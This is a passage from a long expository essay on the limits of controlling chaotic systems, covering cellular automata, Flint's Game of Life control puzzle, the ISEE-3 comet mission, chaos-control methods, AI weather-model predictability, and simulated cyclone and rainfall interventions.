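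Their results don't show that a useful coarse description always exists. They did find a fully predictable one for Rule 110, but it depends on the rule never producing the sequence 01010. A block counts as black only when it reads 01010, so every block is white after the start. They call this description trivial, so it is odd that *Prediction* (2010) presents Rule 110 as having become relatively simple and predictable. They found a better description for a larger automaton that can also run any program. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. They also found numerical signs that almost every automaton has some coarse description at a large enough scale, but they could not prove it, and part of that evidence consists of sequences that never recur.

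### Control without a forecast

Predicting a system is one way to control it, but a small machine might be able to bring a large region into a chosen state without knowing what was there. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) asked whether this is possible in Life, John Conway's two-dimensional automaton. Each cell in Life has eight neighbours. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Patterns in Life can run any program, but the computers hobbyists have built there stop working if almost any single cell changes.

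Flint imagines a grid of 10^30 by 10^30 cells. A designer can set the contents of one corner, 10^20 by 10^20 cells, or one part in 10^20 of the area. The rest is random and hidden from the designer. Flint asks whether the designer could set the corner so that after 10^60 steps the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face.

Richard Kennaway, a reader who replied, pointed out that no design could work every time. The rest of the grid might be empty except for a copy of the designer's corner, rotated by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner. The grid would then keep that symmetry forever, and a smiley face does not have it. Flint amended the question to require success in 99% of cases. He also noted that the target has to be simple. The corner has 2^(10^40) possible settings and the grid has 2^(10^60) possible states, so for any given surroundings nearly all final states are unreachable. Likewise,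 a caller who can choose among a thousand different phone calls can choose among at most a thousand futures.

The random region turns out to be less hostile than it sounds. Oscar Cunningham, reporting what Life hobbyists had agreed on, said it would soon settle into "ash", a scattering of small patterns that stay still or repeat. Rival machines would be very unlikely. A given pattern of n cells has a chance of 1 in 2^n of appearing at any one place, so a grid of 10^60 cells should contain, by luck, any pattern of up to about 200 cells. That is a square of 14 by 14. (Cunningham worked with a larger grid and got 20 by 20.)

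The designer's machine would therefore have to clear ash. Cunningham tried firing gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally, along twenty neighbouring lanes, hoping each collision would destroy more than it created, but ash built up instead. A contributor to *Life inside the game of life*, a thread on a hobbyists' forum, expected any cleaning machine to set off repeated explosions and make no progress. After experiments in October 2021, Dave Greene thought a cleaning mechanism looked much more likely, though still unproven, and that it might even let the machine produce the smiley face more than 99% of the time.

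Flint suspected that any pattern able to do this would have to perceive, think and act in ways recognisable as AI. Several readers disagreed. One, itaibn0, argued that ash is much the same everywhere, so a single cleaning method would work across the whole grid. Finding the method might take great intelligence, but the machine could then repeat it without any. Richard Ngo thought that anyone who could build a stable AI in Life could probably also build something much simpler that draws the face.

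If Greene is right, a tiny region could determine what happens to an enormous one. It would do this by steering for an immense number of steps, using a machine that spreads, clears what it meets and rebuilds. Designing the machine would require almost no information about the particular cells in its way, because the machine would treat them all as ash. This is nearly the opposite of the phone call, which succeeds only if every detail is right.

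The task is also easier in Life than in our world. Many different states in Life lead to the same next state, so a machine can erase unknown patterns around it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that our physics is reversible, which makes Flint's task impossible on average unless we assume something favourable about the surroundings, such as that they are mostly empty. Another reader explained that a machine has to move disorder somewhere else to put one place in order, which takes fuel.

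### Whether a good approximation exists

The hard limits on computation also apply to a superintelligence, but Genewein and colleagues warn against reading much into them, because approximations often suffice. A superintelligence will never play provably perfect chess, since the tree of possible games is too large to search, but it could still beat its opponents. To show that a feat is practically out of reach, a theorist would have to prove that the problem is hard and also that it has no good approximation, and theorists know much less about the second. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems the question of how good an approximation can be may itself be computationally irreducible, in which case the only way to find out would be to look for approximations and run them.

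Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a coarse description of Rule 30 and found none. They tried all 65,534 ways to summarise blocks of four cells as black or white, leaving out the two that give every block the same colour. There are about four billion ways with blocks of five and more than 10^19 with blocks of six, so Rule 30 may still have a coarse description that they missed. A more intelligent searcher would know better where to look. This is probably how intelligence helps most with irreducible processes, but nobody can say beforehand how much such a searcher would find.

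Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no AI can in general work out its own forecast horizon, meaning how far ahead its predictions stay within a tolerable error. Ganguly assumes a reasoning system that is consistent, follows a mechanical procedure and can do arithmetic, a predictor with finite precision, and a deterministic environment with a positive Lyapunov exponent. To be certain of its horizon, the AI would have to establish that its predictions stay within the tolerable error from every possible starting state. Ganguly links this requirement to the halting problem and to Gödel's theorem that such a reasoning system cannot prove its own consistency.

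The paper only sketches its proof. Its conclusion covers arbitrary environments, so it rules out a single method that works for all of them, but an AI could still estimate its horizon in a particular system. Ganguly's own paper contains the horizon formula, which gives an estimate wherever someone has measured how fast errors grow. A planner can also work without proof by comparing old forecasts with what happened, as weather forecasters do every day. This is harder for an act that nobody has tried before. The AI that calls Tbilisi would have to judge its foresight from its record on other calls, some of which might resemble this one only in the coarse description.

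## A comet probe and the control of chaos

In June 1982, NASA engineers began to move ISEE-3, a spacecraft that had been measuring the solar wind for almost four years, onto a route to a comet. It had too little fuel to get there by its own thrust. The engineers made up the difference by exploiting the motion, which can be chaotic, of a body pulled by Earth, the Moon and the Sun at once. The flight supports Gwern's claim that unstable systems take little effort to control. Mathematical work from the 1990s can be used to work out how little, and under what conditions.

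### From a balance point to a comet's tail

NASA launched ISEE-3 in August 1978 and put it into orbit around L1, a point about 1.5 million km from Earth in the direction of the Sun. A craft there circles the Sun in step with Earth, but the balance is unstable. By the standard equations of motion, a small displacement doubles roughly every 16 days. eoPortal's *ISEE-3 / ICE* records 15 corrections during the craft's stay, on average 82 days apart. At that rate, an error grows about 35-fold between corrections, yet the 15 corrections together changed the craft's speed by only 30 metres per second.

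Engineers measure a fuel supply by the total change of speed it can produce. ISEE-3 started with 89 kg of hydrazine, worth about 430 m/s, because nobody had flown such an orbit before and the designers wanted a margin. By June 1982 it had about 310 m/s left, nearly three quarters of the original supply, although a popular account, daviddarling.info's *International Cometary Explorer*, describes the craft as having very little fuel by then. *ICE Encounter Operations* (Fanelli and Morris, 1985) explains that the remaining fuel was still not enough for the craft to reach comet Giacobini–Zinner without help.

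Robert Farquhar, the flight director, proposed using the Moon's gravity to help. When a craft flies past the Moon, gravity bends its path. Its speed relative to the Moon is the same long before and long after the pass, but the Moon is moving around Earth at about a kilometre per second, so a bend in the right direction leaves the craft moving faster relative to Earth. According to Uphoff's *The Art and Science of Lunar Gravity Assist*, a single pass can give a craft that barely reaches the Moon enough energy to escape the Earth-Moon system.

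A burn on 10 June 1982 took ISEE-3 out of its orbit around L1. The spacecraft then explored the tail of Earth's magnetic field, which points away from the Sun, and flew past the Moon in March, April, September and October 1983. On 22 December it made a fifth pass, 119.4 km above the surface. Fanelli and Morris put its speed at about 4,800 km/h before this pass and 8,000 km/h after it, a gain of nearly 900 m/s. NASA renamed the craft the International Cometary Explorer, or ICE. The transfer took five lunar flybys and 15 burns. According to eoPortal, only four of the burns were planned, so the other eleven were presumably corrections.

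When NASA contacted the craft again in 2008, it still had enough fuel to change its speed by about 150 m/s. It had therefore used fuel for at most 160 m/s since June 1982, including corrections on the way to the comet and some burns afterwards. The last pass of the Moon alone changed its speed by more than five times that amount. The craft was the first to visit a comet. On 11 September 1985 it crossed the comet's tail about 7,800 km from the nucleus, as von Rosenvinge, Brandt and Farquhar report in *The International Cometary Explorer Mission to Comet Giacobini-Zinner*.

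The engineers steered ICE with orbital mechanics and a great deal of calculation, although the popular account also calls it the first craft steered by "chaotic control". A general method for controlling chaos with small pushes appeared five years after the comet encounter.

### Holding a chaotic system still

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) starts from the fact that a chaotic system contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. These are patterns that would repeat forever if undisturbed, but the slightest disturbance makes the system leave them. The simplest is a fixed point, a state that the system's rule leaves unchanged. A chaotic system eventually passes close to all of these orbits.

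The operator first picks the most useful pattern. From recordings of the system, without needing its equations, the operator works out where the pattern lies, how fast nearby states move away from it, and how it shifts when an adjustable setting changes slightly. The operator then waits until the system comes close to the pattern on its own, changes the setting just enough to put the next state back on the pattern or on a path that leads to it, and repeats the adjustment at every step.

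The rule x → r x(1 − x), known as the logistic map, is simple enough to do this by hand. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next number, and with the setting r at 3.9 the sequence is chaotic. At the fixed point x = r x(1 − x), so

x = 1 − 1/r = 0.744.

The slope of the rule there is r(1 − 2x) = −1.9. If x is a small distance d above the fixed point, the next value is therefore about 1.9d below it, the one after that 3.6d above it, and so on. Changing r by a small amount Δr moves the next value by x(1 − x)Δr, or 0.191Δr. To cancel the deviation, the operator needs

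−1.9d + 0.191Δr = 0.

If d is 0.001, this gives Δr = 0.01. Raising r from 3.90 to 3.91 for one step brings the deviation below 0.00001. Without the adjustment, the deviation passes 0.01 on the fourth step, and by the ninth step x is 0.39. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, use the same rule with r at 3.8 to keep x alternating between 0.374 and 0.889. They can then turn the control off, wait until x comes close to the fixed point, and hold it there instead.

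Such small adjustments work only when x is already near the fixed point, so the operator has to wait. If r may change by at most 0.01, x must come within 0.001 of the fixed point before the operator can act. At r = 3.9 the values of x span a range about 0.88 wide, so if they were spread evenly, x would come that close about once in 440 steps. Halving the permitted change doubles the average wait. In systems with more variables, the wait usually grows faster as the permitted change shrinks.

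When there is noise, the operator has to keep adjusting r. If a random disturbance of up to 0.0005 hits x at every step, adjustments of up to about 0.005 keep x inside the window. If a disturbance exceeds 0.001, x escapes, and the operator has to wait some hundreds of steps for it to return. Ott and colleagues ran a two-variable map for 1,500 steps with unbounded noise, which was occasionally large enough to cause such escapes. The system spent long periods near the fixed point, interrupted by chaotic bursts, and the bursts were rarer when the noise was weaker.

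Measurement errors do little harm. If the operator misreads x by 0.0002, the adjustment is slightly wrong and the next value misses the fixed point by 1.9 times as much, or 0.00038. The operator then measures again, so the error does not build up.

Boccaletti and colleagues list experiments in which people controlled chaos in a magnetic ribbon, a laser, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart. Ott and colleagues regarded chaos as an advantage, because small adjustments can make a chaotic system follow any of a large number of patterns, but change a stable rhythm only slightly. The patterns must already exist in the system, and some settings can't be used because changing them has no effect in the direction in which the system is moving away from the desired pattern. How to control chaos spread over a large space, as in the atmosphere, was still an open question in 2000.

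### Targeting

Somebody who wants a particular state soon may not be able to wait for it. In 1990 Troy Shinbrot, with Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, proposed pushing the system towards the state instead, a technique known as targeting. It uses the exponential growth of small differences. If differences grow at the rate λ, a push made a time T in advance needs to be only

push ≈ desired shift × e^(−λT).

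The planner simulates the full range of permitted pushes, follows the resulting paths until they spread far enough to cover the target, and picks the push whose path lands there. It can also choose when to push, whereas the operator in *Controlling Chaos* must wait until the system has come near the target.

For the logistic map at r = 3.9, λ is about 0.5 per step. The table gives the push needed to move x by 0.5, more than half its range, and the error that an unknown initial disturbance of 0.00001 causes over the same number of steps.

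| Steps allowed | Push needed | Error from the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.2 |

At 20 steps the push is tiny, but x could end up almost anywhere. If the planner can accept a miss of 0.01, the error reaches that size after about 14 steps, when the push needed is about 0.0005. Combining the two growth formulas gives a rough rule for the smallest push that still hits its target:

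smallest useful push ≈ unknown disturbance × (desired shift / tolerable miss).

A more chaotic system, with a larger growth rate λ, reaches the target sooner but doesn't allow a smaller push. Only better knowledge of the disturbances does that. The push needed is proportional to the remaining noise, so a more capable AI that could account for nine tenths of what used to be noise could use a push a tenth the size.

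Within these limits, targeting can save a great deal of time. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) describes a simulation in which the system would normally have taken about 10 billion time units to come near the chosen state, but took about 10 with targeting. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found a simple version for systems like the logistic map that worked even with noise. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) reported in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* that the technique also worked on a real chaotic system.

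Steering a system towards one of two lasting outcomes is harder. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a simulated system that settles into either of two states, depending on where it starts. The boundary between the two sets of starting points is fractal, meaning intricately folded at every scale, so many starting points lie close to it. The control method mapped routes to the preferred state from a grid of 10,000 starting points, then nudged any run that came near one of these routes by changing a setting of 1.32 by at most 0.01. This raised the share of runs that ended in the preferred state from about 50% to about 70%. Where the boundary is smooth, few starting points lie near it and the method gains almost nothing. Small nudges cannot change the outcome of a run that starts deep inside the region leading to the other state.

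### Why the engineers could aim

ISEE-3's engineers knew the laws of motion almost exactly, could measure where the craft was, and had fuel for corrections. They needed all of this because a close pass of the Moon greatly magnifies errors. The formulas Uphoff gives imply that if the craft approached at 1.2 km/s relative to the Moon, passing 10 km higher in December 1983 would have changed its velocity after the flyby by about 4 m/s. Over 21 months of drifting, this would have put it roughly 200,000 km off course. But *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape* (1984) reports tracking accurate to between 0.1 and 10 km in position, and to 2 cm/s or better in speed. Even an error of 2 cm/s grows to only about 1,100 km in 21 months.

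The engineers could also correct most mistakes later. In the spring of 1984 the mission's scientists calculated that with no further burns the craft would pass about 100,000 km from the comet's nucleus. In *The International Cometary Explorer (ICE) Mission to Comet Giacobini-Zinner (G/Z)*, Brandt, Farquhar and colleagues expected the remaining uncertainty to come mainly from the comet's position, because they could calculate the spacecraft's position very precisely.

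Sunlight makes a comet give off jets of gas, which push it in ways that are hard to predict. "It's like the comet has little rockets," the astronomer Donald Yeomans told the Los Angeles Times (1985). In early September the comet became more active than expected and its orbit shifted, which cut the crossing distance from the planned 10,000 km to 7,800 km. Restoring it in three days would have taken a burn of roughly 8 m/s, which the team thought too risky. On 8 September they made a burn of 2.3 m/s to correct only the sideways error, and estimated that this left the craft within about 600 km of its line, 71 million km from Earth. They could not have corrected for the jets if they had done all their aiming in 1983, because nobody could foresee them.

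The difficult part for Farquhar was getting the diversion approved, not flying it. *The Flight of ISEE-3/ICE* (Farquhar, 1998) describes the political hurdles.

The flight is also a case of someone cleverly finding what others had missed, although people had known the relevant physics for three centuries. Uphoff credits Farquhar with discovering how to use pairs of lunar passes to keep the far end of a craft's orbit pointing along the line from the Sun through Earth as Earth moves around the Sun. Uphoff writes that the idea is obvious once stated, and that Farquhar probably found it through his habit of drawing orbits in a frame that turns with that line. In *Alternative gravity-assist sequences for the ISEE-3 escape trajectory*, Muhonen, Davis and Dunham (1984) report several other flyby sequences that would have worked as routes to the comet, though less well. Uphoff thinks that many useful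 manoeuvres between Earth and Moon remain undiscovered. An AI searching for them could test them in an accurate simulator, which it would not have for a country's politics.

In 1986, engineers made burns that aimed ISEE-3 at another lunar flyby, on 10 August 2014. For most of those 28 years it coasted around the Sun, far from anything that would magnify an error, and it came back on the predicted date. A private group, with NASA's permission, hoped to use the flyby to put it back into orbit near L1. The group calculated that this required a burn of 7 m/s and attempted it on 8 July. The thrusters delivered about 0.15 m/s and then faded because the nitrogen that pushed fuel into them was gone. The craft passed 15,600 km above the Moon and went back into orbit around the Sun.

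## Weather forecasts and attempts to steer storms

The atmosphere constantly magnifies errors, unlike the empty space through which ISEE-3 coasted for 28 years. Forecasters know its physics fairly well and measure it all over the world, yet they can't predict individual weather systems more than about ten days ahead. People have also tried to change the weather, first from aircraft and more recently in simulations. Their attempts give some idea of how small an intervention can be and still have the intended effect.

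### Lorenz's two results

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across chaos while running a weather model with twelve variables. To look more closely at part of an earlier run, he stopped the computer and typed in a line of numbers from an old printout. The computer worked with six decimal places, but the printout showed only three. The American Physical Society gives the example of 0.506127, which Lorenz entered as 0.506. An hour later the computer had simulated about two months of weather. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) quotes Lorenz's account, in which the differences from the earlier run doubled about every four days until all resemblance disappeared in the second month.

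The horizon formula gives nearly the same date. Rounding changed that number by about one part in 4,000, and an error takes twelve doublings, or 48 days, to grow 4,000-fold. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow*, found the same sensitivity in a system of only three equations. In such systems, better measurement always extends the horizon, though slowly.

In 1969 Lorenz proposed that weather forecasts may have a time limit that no reduction of the initial error can extend. Small motions in the atmosphere change faster than large ones, so an error in the position of a gust doubles much sooner than an error in the position of a storm system. Errors in small features also spread to larger ones. Measuring finer and finer detail therefore extends the forecast by less and less time. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that Lorenz had this result in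 mind in his 1972 talk about a butterfly in Brazil. His 1963 equations could not have supported the talk, because they do not describe how flows of different sizes interact.

A sum shows where the limit comes from. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz emphasised, the time an error needs to spread from features of one size to features twice as large falls to about 0.63 of its value each time the size halves. Suppose, for illustration, that the final step, up to the largest weather systems, takes five days. An error that starts in infinitely small features then reaches the largest ones after

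5 + 5 × 0.63 + 5 × 0.63² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days.

Instruments that detect only the largest weather features allow a five-day forecast. Halving the size of the smallest detectable feature once adds about three days to the forecast. The fifth halving adds half a day, and the tenth adds little more than an hour.

The familiar two-week limit arose separately from this calculation. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Later simulations have moved the limit only modestly. In one, reducing errors in the starting data to a tenth of their current size extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In others, which compared nearly identical runs of a detailed model, errors levelled off after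 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

Meteorologists accept Lorenz's general idea more widely than his model. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised an energy distribution that, at the scale of large weather systems, belongs to a different kind of turbulence. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined detailed simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest in the largest features. They suggested that these errors, rather than errors spreading from the smallest scales, may often limit storm forecasts. If so, better measurements of large features could still improve forecasts considerably before they reach Lorenz's limit.

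Whatever its exact length, the limit would apply to any forecaster. Lorenz (1975) explained that if forecasters cannot tell from observations which of several starting states is the true one, they cannot know which of the later states will follow. A superintelligence with the same observations would have the same problem, though it might extract more information from them.

### Starting conditions found with hindsight

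AI weather models have reopened the question of how much further a capable AI might improve forecasts. These neural networks learn from decades of past weather to predict the next few hours, then use each prediction as the input for the next to forecast further ahead. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models have outperformed the best physics-based models on forecasts of up to ten days and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. That speed lets researchers test far more starting conditions than they could before.

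Vonich and Hakim used it to search for the best starting conditions for GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. For each one, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and traced the error back through the network to find how to adjust the starting conditions. They repeated these steps hundreds of times. They began by fitting the first two days and added three more days at a time, because fitting the whole period at once is much harder.

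At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than ordinary ones, and the reduction ranged from 77% to 91% across the starting times. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim extended the fitting to 32 days. These forecasts were about as accurate after 15 days as ordinary forecasts after five. They stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, which requires a correlation of 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal weather. A weaker but statistically detectable advantage lasted until day 33.

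The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the weather. So one of the starting states that fit the measurements about equally well let GraphCast follow the real weather for about a month. But Vonich and Hakim could find it only because they already knew that month's weather. When they applied the average of all 732 adjustments to every forecast, the error fell by only 1–2%. Almost all of the gain came from details specific to each date, which they do not know how to find in advance.

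The required precision is also extreme. Small differences between GraphCast forecasts double about once a day, so two starting states have to agree about a billion times more closely than the resulting 30-day forecasts. Adjustments this fine are far smaller than any thermometer can measure. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic was also too coarse for them, so Vonich and Hakim had to switch to 64-bit numbers to fit more than 14 days.

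They also tested whether the adjustments had corrected the starting weather or merely compensated for GraphCast's faults, by giving the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts became worse. The comparison is slightly biased against the adjustments because Pangu-Weather accepts only part of the information that GraphCast uses. Even so, much of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

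The version of GraphCast in the experiment divides the world into cells one degree wide, about 110 km at the equator. These cells are too large to represent a thunderstorm, so the model leaves out the processes through which Lorenz thought errors grow fastest. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that their results apply only to large weather patterns. But they argue that the real atmosphere must be predictable for at least 30 days at that scale, because the adjusted forecasts followed real weather. They also argue that small errors may affect large patterns less than Lorenz thought.

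Vonich and Hakim were less sure after their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026). They left the starting conditions unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. Changes controlled by 1,536 numbers, equal to about 0.004% of the network's parameters, cut the ten-day error by 71%. Using about 90,000 numbers cut it by 86%, roughly as much as adjusting the starting conditions had. A good fit therefore cannot show whether the error came from the starting conditions or the model, because changing either one can hide errors in the other.

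To separate errors in the starting weather from errors in GraphCast, they adjusted the starting weather and the model together and used Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting weather only if it improved the forecasts of both models. If it helped only GraphCast, they changed GraphCast instead. The table shows how much the adjusted starting weather alone reduced the error over ten days in the forecast height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere.

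| Model | Without the referee | With the referee |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |

The gap between the models shrank from 64 percentage points to 10. The second column is a better guide to how much forecasts might improve with better knowledge of the starting weather. It still relies on hindsight, though, and both models may share errors that the referee cannot detect. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether the 30-day forecasts were evidence of a longer forecasting limit or partly a result of overfitting (matching the accidents of a particular case).

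Even the original result would offer little help to someone choosing a small intervention. It shows that a suitable starting state exists, but finding that state required a record of what happened afterwards. A planner would not have that record, because the future they want has not happened yet.

### What AI weather models leave out

Lorenz's 1969 result implies that smaller differences should grow faster. Physics-based models behave this way, with tiny initial differences growing by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In 2023, however, Tobias Selz and George Craig reported that small differences in Pangu-Weather grew exponentially at the same rate whatever their size. The model was chaotic like Lorenz's 1963 equations but lacked the stronger effect he described in 1969.

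Chen and colleagues tested four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. They started each model on 26 June 2021, when there were many thunderstorms over North America, and compared 50 forecasts from each over five days. In all four, the differences gradually spread to larger features, as they should. The evidence about rapid early growth comes mainly from one model, NeuralGCM. The differences between its forecasts started very small in features about 400 km across and failed to grow quickly. In the other three models, the differences at that size started near their maximum, so they had little room to grow.

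*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why AI weather models miss the butterfly effect yet forecast accurately. The models learn from coarse-grained records, which omit small and fast motions. They can learn how those motions affect large weather patterns on average without reproducing the rapid error growth that comes with them.

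To test this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a simplified atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. The networks trained only on coarse data made accurate forecasts but showed no butterfly effect. The network trained on all the detail reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times as much error. Large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly in the coarsest network than in the simplified atmosphere itself.

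The published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time lacks the effect, and its forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time shows something like the effect, but its forecasts are useful for only two days. This comparison is less convincing because the one-hour version also feeds its own mistakes back into itself 24 times as often.

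The models can run backwards, which supports the explanation. Friction and mixing destroy information about past weather, so a physics-based simulation run in reverse soon becomes unstable. Yet Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained an AI model that worked out past weather from present weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the same design running forwards. A network could do this only if it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

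AI weather models have learned to forecast without representing small disturbances such as single gusts. They resemble coarse descriptions of cellular automata, which are predictable because most small changes do not affect them. This makes the models good at forecasting but poor at finding small disturbances with large effects. A planner could not use them to predict the effect of a single gust. They could also make an intervention look easier to aim than it is, because they underestimate how quickly other small disturbances would interfere.

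### Steering a simulated cyclone

Hurricanes are an obvious target for attempts to steer the weather, but their strength is hard to predict. Physics Today's *Chaos limits predictability of hurricane intensities* describes simulations by Kieu and Moon which suggest that nobody can predict it more than about three days ahead, and probably less for a mature storm. Errors in real forecasts level off at about 8 metres per second of wind speed after four or five days. Even if a single intervention could have a large effect on a hurricane's strength next week, nobody could reliably predict whether it would weaken the storm.

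Many earlier simulations of weather control gave the planner too much information. Researchers simulated a storm once without interference, treated that run as the truth, and then repeated it with an intervention. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* that this method assumes the planner can predict the storm perfectly for the full length of the simulation.

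In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun proposed a fairer test, the control simulation experiment. One simulation stands in for nature, and the controller receives only noisy observations of it. The controller combines these with a model to estimate the current weather, then makes a set of slightly different forecasts. It uses the difference between the forecasts with the best and worst outcomes to design a small push. The experimenters add the push to the simulated nature, and the cycle repeats with new observations. Miyoshi and Sun tried this on Lorenz's three equations from 1963, and most later work used similarly simple systems.

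Sawada and colleagues were the first to apply such a test to a realistic model of a tropical cyclone. Their simulated storm moved over an area 2,000 km square, divided into cells 5 km wide. They made 101 versions of the storm with slightly different humidity, picked one at random to stand in for the real storm, and gave the controller the other 100. The controller received hourly measurements of wind, humidity and temperature.

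Its method adapts a standard forecasting technique, in which weather centres correct their models by calculating what change to the estimated state would best fit a new observation. Sawada and colleagues gave the same kind of program an invented observation from one hour in the future, in which the pressure at the storm's centre had risen to 960 hectopascals from about 955. (Higher central pressure generally means weaker winds.) The program then calculated which small change to the present state would best fit that observation. It could only remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air, within 500 km of the centre, once an hour for 72 hours.

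The storm weakened in five of six runs. The controller mostly removed moisture about 250 km from the centre, on the side where air was rising most strongly. This reduced condensation in the ring of tall clouds around the eye, which releases the heat that drives the storm. The runs differed in how many places the controller could treat, and the one with the fewest failed. In the other five, the storm weakened by about the same amount in the end, but a clear effect took longer to appear when the controller could treat fewer places. Each setting had only one run, so the exact point at which the method stops working is uncertain, and Sawada and colleagues leave estimating the success rate to future work.

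They estimate that each hourly intervention could cover less than 1,000 km². In 2022 Hlywiak and Nolan concluded that weakening a cyclone by cooling the sea would require cooling about 100,000 km², which they considered infeasible. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the area it treats moves. If the controller treated a different 1,000 km² every hour, it would cover 72,000 km² in three days.

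The interventions are also small only compared with the storm. Removing half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air, through a layer 500 metres deep, would take out nearly 300,000 tonnes of water for every 1,000 km². Sawada and colleagues equate this to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25–50%. Thin chemical films have reduced evaporation by up to half under ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work on the open ocean under a cyclone, or what other effects they would have there. The operation would also have to move to a new place every hour.

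The test also made control easier than it would be in reality in other ways. The controller used the same model that generated the simulated nature, so its forecasts had no errors from faulty physics. It received wind measurements accurate to 0.1 metres per second at every second grid point, far more than anyone could collect inside a real cyclone. Sawada and colleagues showed, in simulation, that one-hour forecasts can be enough to steer a storm for three days, provided that the controller keeps observing and acting. They say they were not trying to show that cyclones are controllable.

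Attempts on real hurricanes have been much less precise. Sawada and colleagues recount that in September 1961 a crew flew into Hurricane Esther with eight canisters of silver iodide and seeded the wall of cloud around its eye. A second aircraft then measured a drop in the energy of nearby winds. The US government's Project STORMFURY continued such experiments until the early 1980s, but researchers never confirmed that seeding reliably weakened hurricanes.

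A real storm happens only once, so researchers could not observe how strong Esther would have been without seeding. If forecasts of wind speed can miss by 8 metres per second, a smaller reduction could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. Sawada and colleagues could run their simulated storm again without the controller. Outside a simulation, a controller could still steer a storm by observing it and responding, but researchers would have to treat many storms before they knew whether it was working.

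### Letting a computer look for the push

Sawada and colleagues chose in advance what the controller could change and left the program to find where and when. Others have given computers a similar task for heavy rain. Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design*, compared four search methods that need no knowledge of the equations. Each proposes a change to the wind, runs a physics-based weather model to see how much rain falls, and uses the result to choose another proposal. (One of the four, random search, ignores the earlier results and serves as a baseline.)

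They first simulated a single small cloud on a grid of 3,880 cells. Changing the wind in one cell reduced the rain over the next hour. They then simulated the weather over Japan and Korea on 15 July 2007, with cells 20 km wide, and tried to reduce six hours of rain in one region. Changing the wind in one cell had a negligible effect, even though each cell covered 400 km². To get a useful reduction, they had to change the wind over about 10,000 km², through the five lowest layers of the model. They consider the size of this intervention a major obstacle.

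The search was fairly easy. The best method was Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how well untried options would work and uses it to pick the next trial. When Higuchi and colleagues allowed one intervention at the start, the method had to choose only a location and the two components of the wind change. With 300 trial simulations, most of its ten runs found equally good solutions. A more intelligent searcher could have needed fewer simulations, but it would probably not have found a much better answer to the same problem. It might have found a better way to set up the problem, for instance by changing something other than wind or by acting earlier.

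Acting earlier would allow a smaller push, as in the targeting experiments, but it would also give errors in the planner's knowledge more time to grow. Higuchi and colleagues did not face this trade-off because they designed and tested each intervention in the same noise-free model.

Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, searched for interventions using GenCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GenCast produces a forecast by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. Ueyama and colleagues nudged each step towards weather that would lead to less rain in a chosen region 12 hours later. Their proposed intervention was the difference between the nudged forecast and the ordinary one, a set of changes to temperature and wind. Finding one took about eight seconds.

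They tried this on 219 episodes of extreme rain from 2022. The predicted rain in the region fell by 31% to 85%, depending on how strongly they nudged the model. An existing method for attacking forecasting models cut it by 95%. But that method changed the weather most at high altitudes, which matter less for such rain, and in some cases the rain disappeared without appearing elsewhere. It probably exploited a weakness in GenCast rather than showing a way to prevent rain. Greer's searches for the best trebuchet had a similar problem.

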